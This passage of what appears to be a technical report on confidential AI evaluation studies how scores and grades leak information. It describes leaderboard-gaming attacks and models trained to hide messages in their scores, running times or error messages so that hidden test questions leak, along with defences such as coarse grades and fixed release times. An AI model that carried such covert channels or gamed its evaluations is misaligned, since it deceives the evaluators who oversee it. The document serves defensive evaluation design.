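The gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published overall score and the best score on the held-out questions. Each gap figure is the 90th percentile across trials. A false winner is a final router that beat all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

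On HELM Lite, the attacker received scores for nearly 13,000 routers in an average trial when there were many criteria. When there was only one score, random routers set just two records in all 250 trials, so the attacker had almost nothing to combine. But using a single score did not protect LiveBench, where the attacker produced a false winner in three trials out of four with only 204 reused questions.

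Allouah and Duchi also tried withholding scores unless a router improved on every earlier submission by a minimum margin. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut the false-winner rate to 66.8 percent with many criteria and to 8.4 percent with one score. Wider margins reduced the rate further but eventually hid real improvements.

The experiment shows a weakness, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it affects ordinary model development. Their routers were nearly free to test because the two models' answers had already been recorded, whereas a developer would have to pay for tens of thousands of runs in an enclave. Few developers would build random routers unless they meant to game the test. Finding out whether honest development causes the same problem would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and then testing those models on fresh questions.

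### Why real competitions show so little overfitting

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings of 120 Kaggle competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting", although participants could submit repeatedly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that thousands of papers had used as a test. When researchers collected new photographs, the models ranked in almost the same order. Their absolute accuracy did shift, however, which would matter more to an evaluator with a fixed pass mark than to someone comparing models.

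By contrast, *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) cites competitions in its introduction as showing "significant evidence of overfitting". The remark motivates a mathematical paper and comes with no new data, so the survey of 120 competitions is much stronger evidence about what usually happens, though it doesn't rule out serious overfitting in a particular case.

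ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the ARC-AGI puzzles, has raised concerns about its own test. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions since 2019 had used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores on them. Each score could reveal a "tiny but non-zero amount of information" about the puzzles. A score from 0 to 100 leaks at most 6.66 bits, so 10,000 scores leak at most about 66,600 bits. The paper warned of a risk but did not measure overfitting.

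The organisers proposed using one set of puzzles for scores during a competition and another for the final result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the successor test, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 puzzles in each set. *ARC Prize 2024* claims that the separation eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private set, but this seems too strong if several competitions use the same final set, because participants could learn from one year's final scores before entering the next.

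The attacks show what a participant could do, which is compatible with the Kaggle survey's findings about what participants usually did. Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary participants behave as though they were using the Ladder. If they ignore small changes in score and build only on clear improvements, they adapt little to the chance variation in each result. Allouah and Duchi's findings weaken this explanation for tests with many criteria, because developers can respond to clear improvements under many different weightings of those criteria.

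The similarity of real models probably helps too, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. Two sets of random answers to 1,000 yes/no questions differ on about half of them, and their scores typically differ by 2.2 percentage points through luck. If two models differ on only 2 percent of the questions, the typical gap from luck falls to about 0.4 points, so picking the higher scorer rewards luck much less. Blum and Hardt noticed that the best entries in the photograph competition tended to fail on the same examples.

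Tests whose questions have many possible answers are also harder to fit. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work to this effect. An answer to an ARC puzzle is a whole grid of coloured squares, so random guesses almost always score zero and the majority-vote attack gets no useful information from the scores. This makes the 10,000 scores somewhat less worrying. This protection does not apply to a router that chooses between two capable models, because the router has only two options on each question, however many answers are possible.

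*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* also examined software that automatically adjusts a model's settings to improve its score on validation data. The paper found no sign in about 60 percent of runs that this had made the result worse on a separate test, but in a large minority of runs it had.

Incentives may matter most. A Kaggle participant gains nothing by overfitting the public leaderboard when the second hidden set decides the prize. A confidential evaluation may have only one set of questions, and a developer could profit from a good grade whether or not its model deserves it. Allouah and Duchi point out that developers have a reason to game language-model rankings because the rankings are commercially important. The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring about honest developers but provide little evidence about dishonest ones.

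### How many bits a test can withstand

Esposito and colleagues connect the measurement of leakage to the reliability of a score. Suppose an evaluator draws n questions independently from a large pool, and a model's true accuracy is the share of the whole pool it would answer correctly. For a model chosen without any knowledge of the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is off by more than η to 2 × e^(−2nη²). If the developer chose the model after seeing releases that leak at most b bits about the questions, the limit becomes:

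P(score off by more than η) ≤ 2^b × 2 × e^(−2nη²)

Leaking b bits multiplies the bound on the chance of a misleading score by at most 2^b. Here b is the maximal leakage, which covers every fact an observer might want to guess.

The proof follows the earlier bounds on guessing but replaces the observer's original chance of a correct guess with Hoeffding's limit. The table now has a row for each set of questions and a column for each model the developer might submit, and the largest entries in each column add up to 2^b. The developer knows the questions only through the releases, so b cannot exceed their total leakage.

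The table shows how much leakage a test can withstand if the parties accept a 0.1 percent chance of an error above 5 percentage points.

| Questions | Limit on the chance of such an error with no leakage | Leakage tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3% | none |
| 2,000 | 0.009% | 3.5 bits |
| 5,000 | less than one in a billion | 25 bits |
| 10,000 | less than one in a billion billion | 61 bits |

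For 10,000 questions, 2nη² is 50, and 2^b × 2 × e^(−50) stays below 0.001 as long as no more than b = 61 bits leak. For 1,000 questions, the bound is above 0.1 percent before anything leaks. If the parties accepted a 5 percent chance of error, just under 2 bits could leak with 1,000 questions, about as much as one grade from 1 to 4 reveals. For 100 questions, the formula offers no guarantee even for the first score.

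In the running example, the developer submits its twelfth model after seeing eleven releases, which leak at most 66 bits in total. If the three hazard areas share 10,000 questions and the parties want all the scores to be reliable, 66 bits is slightly too much. The upper bound on the chance of a 5-point error in any one score rises from 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent.

The requirement is lower if each area has its own independently drawn questions. Eleven biology grades leak at most 22 bits about the biology questions, so using about 4,600 biology questions would keep the chance of a 5-point error in the biology score below 0.1 percent. If the enclave published only the highest grade so far, about 2,700 questions would be enough.

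The savings are larger over a long series. Suppose a participant makes 1,000 submissions to a leaderboard that publishes scores in steps of 5 percentage points. The formula requires about 610,000 questions for the same guarantee if the leaderboard publishes every score, and about 21,000 if it publishes only the highest score so far. Blum and Hardt's proof for the Ladder uses essentially the same formula, but replaces b with the number of bits needed to record the history.

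These figures are what the theorem can guarantee, and a test may tolerate more leakage. Zheng's version of the majority-vote attack, which gives an idea of how much more, uses one bit per submission, whether the score was above half. On 10,000 yes/no questions, it needs about 250 submissions, or 250 bits, to gain 5 percentage points. That is about four times the 61 bits that the theorem allows, though a better attack might need fewer. On 1,000 questions, Zheng's version needs only about 25 submissions.

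Esposito and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one that uses mutual information instead of maximal leakage. The earlier theorem limits the chance of a misleading score to an amount proportional to the mutual information divided by nη², so doubling the number of questions only halves the limit. In the maximal-leakage bound, the number of questions appears in the exponent, so adding 1,000 questions allows another 7 bits of leakage.

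The same multiplication applies to pass marks. Suppose a test has at most a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly clearing any particular dangerous model. If the developer has learned at most 10 bits about the questions, the chance that it submits a dangerous model and the test wrongly clears it is at most about one in a thousand. After 20 bits, the bound exceeds 1, so the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

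## Studies that infer a model's hidden properties from its scores

Scores can also reveal facts about the model being tested. One of the more useful facts for a rival is the parameter count, the number of weights in the model. It strongly affects how much computing each answer takes, so a rival can use it to estimate a competitor's costs. A rival can also use it to judge whether a better model is cleverly designed or just bigger. Most leading developers keep the count secret, but in 2026 two researchers published ways to estimate it from a model's answers alone.

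### Counting the facts a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) relies on the fact that a model has to store whatever it cannot work out. Better training can make a small model better at algebra, but the model cannot work out the year a particular museum opened by reasoning. Earlier research suggests models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows many obscure facts must be large.

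The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Many are about when an institution was founded, or about a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Li sorted the questions by trying them on six models of increasing size. For example, Li put a question in the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. After removing 89 faulty questions, most of them about researchers who share a name with someone else, Li averaged each model's accuracy over the seven tiers.

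To convert accuracy into size, Li tested 93 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose sizes are therefore public. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

accuracy = 0.159 × log10(parameters) + a constant

In a line fitted to the accuracy and size of 93 models, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line has an R-squared of 0.91, so it accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy among those models. Researchers can also use the line to estimate a model's size from its accuracy when the developer has not disclosed the size.

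Li checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn, refitting the line to the other 92 and predicting the missing model's size. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 percent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 percent. To contain the true size 90 percent of the time, a range has to run from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. Some predictions were much worse, such as 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

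For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the method gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li warns that estimates above a trillion rest on only two calibration points. The set of 93 models also excludes some that refused unusually often or whose later training had damaged their performance, so the error rates may be higher for an unknown model.

The estimates also depend on how the test treats wrong answers. An earlier version of the paper subtracted points for them, and two outside readers found that the scoring Li described did not match the scoring in the code. The current version has no penalty. According to Li, changing the penalty barely affects how well the line fits the open-weight models, but it shifts the estimates for proprietary models by a factor of two or three, depending on the developer. A good fit to open-weight models is therefore weak evidence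 that the estimate for a particular proprietary model is right.

### Why refusals produce lower bounds

Developers train some models to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure. Li's scoring gives a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model may get no credit for questions it could have answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 percent of the questions and the newer one refused 85 percent. Based on their overall scores, Li's line would make the newer model less than a twentieth the size of the older one, but a change in training is a far more likely explanation for the gap.

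Li treats the size estimate as a lower bound for models that refuse often, because refusals can make a model appear to know less than it does, but not more. Nobody can tell from the score how far the true size is above that bound, since a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

### Finishing sentences from famous books

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests models on 37 popular texts rather than on obscure facts. The texts, which include *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, are so widely copied that almost every large model has probably trained on them. The tester gives the model a short fragment and asks for the next word. Larger models remember more of these texts, so they get more of the words right.

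Nikolić used fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words or word pieces, and took each length from 100 random positions in each text. Nikolić gave the model each fragment in five differently worded prompts and counted the answer as correct if any of the five produced the right word. To separate memory from general skill at predicting words, Nikolić also measured accuracy on four obscure texts and subtracted it from the raw figures. Keeping both the raw and the adjusted figures gives 444 numbers per model.

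Principal component analysis then reduces these to one. This technique finds the weighted combination of many measurements that varies most from one model to another. If z is a model's value on that combination, the fitted curve is:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

The curve fits 19 open-weight models of 8 to 405 billion parameters with an R-squared of 0.95. When Nikolić held out each model in turn, all 19 predictions were within a factor of two. A second test compares two models text by text to decide which is larger, and about 90 percent of its positive decisions were correct.

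Those 19 models are all dense, which means they use every parameter for every word. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters at a time. For these, the method gives only a lower bound. Nikolić sets this bound at half the size given by the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly outperforms, whichever is greater. The bound held for all 16 open-weight mixtures that Nikolić tested, but it ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. For one model with a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion.

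Bounds this loose are poor evidence about differences between versions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all received a bound of 111 billion parameters, which Nikolić interprets as a sign that OpenAI has stopped increasing its models' size. But 111 billion is the size of one of the dense comparison models, and three models of quite different sizes could all outperform it without outperforming the next larger one.

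The method assumes that different models were trained on the famous texts about equally often. Nikolić could not inspect the training data, but found that the 37 texts ranked in much the same order of difficulty for different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation was only 0.43 for the four obscure texts. The assumption can fail for a model trained mainly on computer code, and a developer could defeat the method by training a model to forget famous books.

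The two methods can also show changes in opposite directions. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, Li's accuracy figure fell by 7 points, while Nikolić's lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion. More frequent refusals could explain the fall in Li's figure.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates aspects of a model's architecture from the output of a restricted commercial API rather than from released scores.

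### What ordinary test scores reveal

Evaluators testing whether a model is dangerous would not normally ask it about museums or have it complete *Alice in Wonderland*. Ordinary tests are less informative about a model's size. Li compared several of these tests with the knowledge probes on the same open-weight models.

| Test | Models | R-squared with size | Knowledge probes, same models |
|---|---|---|---|
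| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The relationship between a model's score and its size goes out of date faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Models of the same size scored about two percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond for each month later they were released, so a rival using a year-old calibration would mistake a well-trained small model for a much larger one.

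Outsiders also try to infer a model's undisclosed training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used benchmark scores to estimate it for 11 models that lacked other estimates, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reliability of such estimates depends on how much training efficiency varies.

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Ten times as much compute typically raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent, but differences in compute explain only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency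 would need 41 times as much compute to match the score of one at the 90th percentile.

A record-breaking score is better evidence of a model's size. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, so a rival who sees a new record can be fairly confident that the developer trained a very large model.

### One ability behind many scores

A score in one subject can also be evidence of ability in others. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same approach to AI, treating 39 models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

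Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, only a little below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis and found one large component, a second that was only borderline significant, and others that looked like noise. The second component roughly separated models good at acting as autonomous agents from those good at vision and mathematics.

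Other studies assume a single component from the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places results from many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models with no benchmarks in common. A similar index from Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, although its makers call the assumption of a single number "over-simplified".

These correlations matter when the parties decide which grades to publish. Suppose abilities in cyber and biology have a rank correlation of 0.68 and follow bell curves, and each grade from 1 to 4 goes to a quarter of all models. Someone who sees only the cyber grade can guess the biology grade correctly about 48 percent of the time, up from 25 percent without it. The cyber grade leaks about 0.9 bits about the biology grade, even if the enclave never releases the biology grade.

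The true figure for a rival is probably lower. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when a set of models spans many years, because newer models are better at almost everything. A rival usually wants to compare a new model with others of the same generation, which differ less in general ability. Correlation also makes the three grades partly redundant, so together they may reveal less than three unrelated grades would. The ceiling is still 6 bits, because all 64 combinations remain possible.

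### A size estimate in bits

To express these findings in bits, we need to know how uncertain the rival was at first. Li's ranges for leading proprietary models run from 74 billion to 17 trillion parameters. Suppose the rival starts with a similar range, from 64 billion to 16.4 trillion. The top is 256 times the bottom, so the range divides into eight bands that each cover a factor of two, starting with 64 to 128 billion. If all eight are equally likely, the rival has a 12.5 percent chance of guessing the right band, and learning it for certain would give the rival 3 bits of information.

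Suppose the rival sees the model's exact score on Li's test. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread that Li's 90 percent range implies, the rival guesses the right band about 44 percent of the time. This is about 3.5 times more often than without the score, so the score leaks 1.8 bits.

A grade from 1 to 4 can leak at most 2 bits. A grade based on this score cannot leak more than the score does, so the limit here is 1.8 bits. If each grade covered two neighbouring bands of estimated size, it would leak about 1.6 bits.

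The same calculation works for training compute. If the rival's uncertainty about compute also spans eight doublings, and the rival knows the developer and release period, the spread that Mertens and colleagues found implies the figures in the second row below.

| What the rival sees | Secret | Chance of naming the right band | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | either | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| Exact MMLU-Pro score | training compute | 29% | 1.2 |
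| Knowledge-probe score as four grades | parameter count | 38% | 1.6 |
| Exact knowledge-probe score | parameter count | 44% | 1.8 |
| Ceiling for any single four-value grade | either | 50% | 2 |

Reporting one of four grades instead of the exact score removes only about 0.2 bits of information, because the estimate was already too imprecise for the finer detail to help much. Coarse grades give more protection to secrets that the exact score would reveal precisely, such as the score itself.

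A rival may need only an estimate within a factor of two of the truth. The best blind guess is that close 25 percent of the time. Li's method was that close for 72 percent of the held-out models, which is 2.9 times as often and corresponds to 1.5 bits. A lower bound provides less information. Nikolić's bound of 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 would rule out the two lowest bands and most of the third, but it would raise the chance of naming the right band only from 12.5 to about 19 percent.

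### From knowledge probes to hazard grades

None of these experiments used a coarse hazard grade. Li and Nikolić designed their questions to measure model size, recorded accuracy in fine detail and calibrated it on public models. A grade for help with making dangerous organisms depends on specialist knowledge, reasoning and willingness to answer, all of which can change while size stays the same. The factor-of-two accuracy therefore doesn't apply to such a grade, and the MMLU-Pro figures are a better guide to what an honest hazard test would reveal about a model's size. Even those figures assume that the rival sees an exact score rather than one of four grades.

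An outside rival would also have trouble calibrating a size estimate because, unlike the evaluator, it doesn't have the hidden questions to run on models of known size. If the evaluator also publishes grades for open-weight models, a rival can use those, though four possible grades would allow only a rough calibration.

An evaluator who wanted to learn a model's size could hide knowledge probes among the biology questions. The developer can't read the questions, so it might not notice, and the biology grade could leak 1.6 bits about size. The developer therefore cannot assume that a grade labelled "biology" reveals only facts about biology. Each grade can still leak at most 2 bits, whatever the questions ask. Adding probes in all three areas would not help the evaluator much, because most of the error in the size estimate comes from differences between models, which more questions would not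 remove.

The findings about a common factor apply better to hazard tests, because these tests resemble the ordinary benchmarks that the findings concern. A rival who sees a 4 in cyber has good reason to think the model is strong in other fields too. A 1 is harder to interpret because, as with Li's refusals, the model may lack the ability or the developer may have trained it not to help. If the enclave tests a version with its safeguards removed, this ambiguity largely disappears, so low grades also become more informative.

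Released answers allow inferences that grades do not. Li compared pairs of models on rare facts that both got wrong, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Unrelated models almost never did. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56 percent of the time, which suggests they share weights. Most later versions in the GPT-5 series matched their predecessors less than 10 percent of the time, which suggests OpenAI had retrained them or substantially changed the underlying model. Some of these comparisons rest on only a dozen or so shared errors, and outsiders cannot check them. But an evaluator who reads the answers, as AVERI's staff did in the 2026 pilot, could look for such matches if the test included suitable questions. An evaluator who saw only three grades could not, because grades don't show which wrong answers a model gave.

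## Choosing what to release so that it reveals less

An evaluator who reads a model's answers can learn far more than one who sees only three grades. The two parties choose the release format before the first round. They can compare formats by their ceilings, where a format's ceiling is the most bits one release can reveal, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible releases.

| Format | Possible releases | Ceiling, one round | Additive ceiling, twelve rounds |
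|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 12 bits |
| One grade from 1 to 4 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Three grades from 1 to 4 | 64 | 6 | 72 |
| Accuracy in whole percentages | 101 | 6.7 | 80 |
| Exact accuracy on 10,000 questions | 10,001 | 13.3 | 159 |
| A pass/fail mark for each of 1,000 questions | 2^1,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |

An exact score on 10,000 questions has a much lower ceiling than separate marks for 1,000 questions, because the score doesn't show which questions the model got right. A developer who wants to know what to fix might ask for a compromise, such as separate scores on ten topics with 100 questions each. Those scores have 101^10 possible combinations, so their ceiling is 66.6 bits.

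### Hiding a message in the score

Either party might try to make the score reveal something else. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of 10,000 hidden questions concern viruses. It trains a model to answer questions about viruses correctly and all others wrongly, then submits it for testing. If the model does this reliably, its score equals the number of virus questions. Nobody could detect the trick by reading the code, because the behaviour is in the model's weights.

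The evaluator could do something similar in its grading code, since the design by Trask and colleagues lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. If the model answers 7,312 questions correctly, the hidden code could keep the first two digits and replace the last two with a number that encodes a fact about the model, such as which of 100 books it recites most accurately. The reported accuracy would be off by less than one percentage point.

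An estimate of typical leakage does not cover such tricks. Among models without hidden code, the score might have almost no connection with the number of virus questions, so an estimate from past submissions would be near zero. The limits in the table still hold, because the leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of columns in the channel, whatever the probabilities are, and hidden code can change the probabilities but can't add a column. The developer in the example therefore learns at most 13.3 bits from an exact score. From a grade between 1 and 4, it would learn at most 2 bits, perhaps which quarter of the scale contains the number it wants.

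The limit for separate marks is too high to offer much protection. A model that retains earlier questions while answering later ones could use 1,000 marks to encode about 125 characters of a hidden question.

The count is complete only if both parties can read the code that writes the release. That code should accept one of the agreed values and write only that value. If the hidden code wrote the release itself, it could pass the recipient a message by adding spaces after a grade or varying the number of decimal places.

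### Coarser results

Merging several scores into one grade never raises the ceiling on how much a release can reveal, and it causes no errors for people who need only the distinctions the grades keep. People who need finer distinctions may have to guess. Suppose grade 3 covers scores from 50 to 74, and a regulator considers a model dangerous from 60 upwards. If all scores within the grade are equally common and the regulator treats every 3 as dangerous, 40 percent of those decisions are false alarms. If it clears every 3, 60 percent are false passes. Putting a grade boundary at 60 avoids both errors, provided everyone who relies on the grade agrees on that number.

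Two coarse formats with the same ceiling can reveal very different amounts over repeated rounds. Smith compares a password check, which shows whether a guess equals the secret, with a test that shows whether the secret is larger than the guess. Both have two possible results and a ceiling of 1 bit. After k password guesses, there are only k + 1 possible outcomes, because either one of the guesses was right or none was. The other test can produce 2^k outcomes if the guesser chooses well. Over twelve rounds, this is 13 outcomes against 4,096. If the secret has a million equally likely values, the chance of guessing it rises to 13 in a million with the password check and 4,096 in a million, or about 0.4 percent, with the other test. A movable pass mark works like the second test, so the parties should fix the mark.

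### Random noise

The enclave can also protect a secret by sometimes reporting the wrong result. For a pass/fail test, let a be the share of dangerous models that pass and b the share of safe models that fail. If a and b add up to less than 1, the largest entries in the two columns are 1 − b and 1 − a, so:

ceiling = log2 ( 2 − a − b )

Lowering the ceiling from one bit to half a bit requires the error rates a and b to add up to 0.59. If the parties split the errors evenly, the enclave reports the wrong result 29 percent of the time. Among 1,000 models of which 50 are dangerous, about 15 dangerous ones would pass and 278 safe ones would fail. The parties could instead rule out false passes and accept a false-alarm rate of 59 percent. Few evaluators would accept either arrangement to lower the ceiling by half a bit.

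Noise is more useful for detailed scores, although rounding often works just as well. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) compares rounding with randomised response, which reports the true value with some probability and otherwise picks another at random. It proves that when both methods leak the same amount and the data are precise enough, rounding distorts the data no more than randomised response does. The theorem concerns tables of data in which the secret is the share of records in one category, so it doesn't establish the same result for AI tests.

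If scores are whole percentages and leakage must stay within 2 bits, randomised response can report the true score only 4 percent of the time, whereas four broad grades have the same ceiling and are always accurate. Randomised response does badly here because its wrong answers can fall anywhere on the scale. If the enclave instead adds a random whole number between −12 and 12, there are 125 possible reports, none with a probability above 1/25, so the column maxima add up to 5 and the ceiling is 2.3 bits. Rounding to the middle of bands 25 points wide gives five possible reports, with the same ceiling and the same largest error as adding the random number.

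Rounding reveals less than adding noise once the parties repeat the test. An unchanged score always rounds to the same value, so the leakage stays at 2.3 bits, while fresh noise averages out and eventually reveals the exact score. The enclave could prevent this averaging by calculating the noise from a secret key and the model's fingerprint, so that the same model always gets the same noise. But a developer could get new noise by changing one unimportant weight, which changes the fingerprint.

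### A fixed time for every result

The time a result leaves the enclave can also depend on the model and the questions. If a run takes up to an hour and the recipient can see to the second when the three grades arrive, there are 3,600 possible arrival times and the ceiling rises from 6 bits to 17.8. A developer could exploit this by training a model to write very long answers to questions about viruses. Holding each result until the next quarter-hour leaves four possible times and lowers the ceiling to 8 bits. Releasing the grades at a fixed time returns it to 6.

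With a single release time, everyone waits as long as the slowest permitted run takes. The parties also need a rule for runs that have not finished by then. If unfinished runs receive the most hazardous grade, slow but harmless models cause false alarms. If they receive the least hazardous grade, a developer can get a dangerous model through by making it slow. Reporting "unfinished" avoids both errors but adds another possible result to the set that can be released.

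Allowing only a few release times amounts to bucketing, a defence cryptographers use against timing attacks. *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* (Terauchi and Antonopoulos) studies when it works. One example is a login program that compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. The response time reveals how many bits matched, so an attacker can find a 64-bit password in 64 guesses. With four buckets, the paper's formula implies that an attacker needs more than 262,000 guesses to be certain of success.

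But bucketing fails completely for some other programs. In one counterexample, the attacker names a position in the secret, and the program takes longer if the bit there is a 1. Two buckets are enough to show the difference, so n queries reveal all n bits of the secret, even if the attacker plans every query in advance.

In a second example, the attacker has to adapt each query to the earlier results. The running time is the sum of a secret number and a number the attacker supplies, and the two buckets show only whether the sum exceeds a fixed limit. The attacker can search by repeated halving, as an evaluator can with a movable pass mark, and finds a 32-bit secret in 32 queries.

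Terauchi and Antonopoulos point out that capacity can't be used to detect this weakness, because a program with two response times has a capacity of 1 bit whether or not repeated queries can extract the whole secret. The objection applies to anyone who treats a one-round figure as a total. Under the additive rule, the limit for n queries is n bits, which is exactly what the attacker obtains in the first counterexample.

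Bucketing is safer if the running time depends only on the secret and not on anything the attacker supplies. The paper proves that with k buckets, the attacker's chance of success is then at most 1 − 1/k plus their chance without timing information. For two buckets this is slightly over one half, which is a weak guarantee. A simple argument gives a better guarantee, that seeing the bucket multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most k, because an attacker who can't see the response time could guess the bucket at random and be right one time in k. Repeating the query doesn't help the attacker, because the bucket never changes.

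An AI evaluation doesn't meet this condition, because the developer supplies the model and the running time depends on both the model and the hidden questions. A single release time is therefore better than several buckets.

The counterexamples also apply to grades because the proofs depend only on the number of possible observations. For example, a developer whose submission scores exactly the pass mark on a set of yes/no questions can reverse one answer and submit again. The new pass or fail grade shows whether the old answer was right, as in Zheng's attack on ranked leaderboards.

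### Refusing to answer

The parties might want the enclave to withhold any result that would reveal too much when combined with earlier ones. Database researchers call this query auditing. An auditing program checks each query against the earlier answers and blocks it if answering would expose someone's data.

Harmless-looking totals can combine in unexpected ways. An example from Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, can be read as a test of four questions, w, x, y and z, each worth 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the enclave releases totals for three overlapping topics:

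x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

Because each mark is 0 or 1, these totals have only one solution. They would have many if the marks could be any numbers. The last two totals show that x and y are equal, and the first then requires both to be 0. The model therefore got x and y wrong and the other two right.

A refusal can reveal as much as an answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal an individual number. That is true only if the largest is 5, because all three must then be 5. A larger value, such as 7, would not show which number was 7. The user can therefore work out all three numbers from the refusal.

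A refusal can also reveal more once a later answer is released. Suppose each secret lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal a value to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore cannot be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

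*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) describes a remedy called simulatable auditing, which the three first presented in 2005. When deciding whether to refuse a new query, the auditor may use only the queries so far and the answers it has already given, not the secret data or the true answer to the new query. The user could make the same decision from the same information, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

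The drawback is that the auditor has to refuse more often. After it has released the sum of 15, it must always refuse to name the largest number, because the three numbers might all be 5. It must refuse even if the numbers are really 2, 4 and 9 and the answer would have been safe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, a 2014 paper, proposes another auditor that avoids leaking information through its refusals and can handle mixtures of sums, maxima and minima.

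Suppose the enclave in an AI evaluation publishes grades from 1 to 3 but withholds a 4 because criminals might look for dangerous models. Anyone who knows the rule will read silence as a 4. Silence therefore counts as a fourth possible release, and the format can still reveal up to 2 bits. Silence also reveals information if a developer can see the grade before deciding whether to publish it, since readers will suspect that an unpublished grade was bad.

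The parties can avoid the problem by basing refusals on facts that every recipient already knows. For example, the enclave could refuse a thirteenth round, or a second round within the same month. But if it refuses to test an unchanged model, the developer learns nothing, while the evaluator learns that the new version is identical to the old one.

When a refusal does depend on a secret, the parties have to count it as a possible result. If the enclave can withhold each of the three grades separately, each area has five possible results and the ceiling rises from 6 bits to log2(125), or about 7. The parties have to count error messages too, because a developer can train a model to cause an error whenever it receives a certain kind of question. A free-text error message could leak hundreds of bits, so the enclave should replace it with one of a few fixed codes.

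### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a release. If the records are the hidden questions, replacing question 40 with any other question changes the probability of each release by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε is small, replacing the question barely changes these probabilities. Some definitions cover only adding or removing a record. Under those definitions, replacing a question counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the maximum factor becomes e^(2ε), as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) show in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*.

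A common method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which large values become exponentially less likely. If one question can change the number of correct answers by at most 1, noise with an average size of 1/ε questions is enough, which is 10 questions for ε = 0.1. On a test of 10,000 questions, this noise shifts the score by 0.1 percentage points on average and by more than half a point 0.7 percent of the time. On a test of 100 questions, the same protection shifts the score by 10 points on average.

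The method assumes that one question can't change the score by more than 1. But a developer could train a model to answer every question wrongly if any of them mentions anthrax, and one question would then change thousands of answers. To prevent this, the enclave has to give each question to a fresh copy of the model that has not processed the others.

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, worked out how much a differentially private release can leak. Let v be the number of possible values of each record, all equally likely, and u the number of records. The min-entropy leakage is at most:

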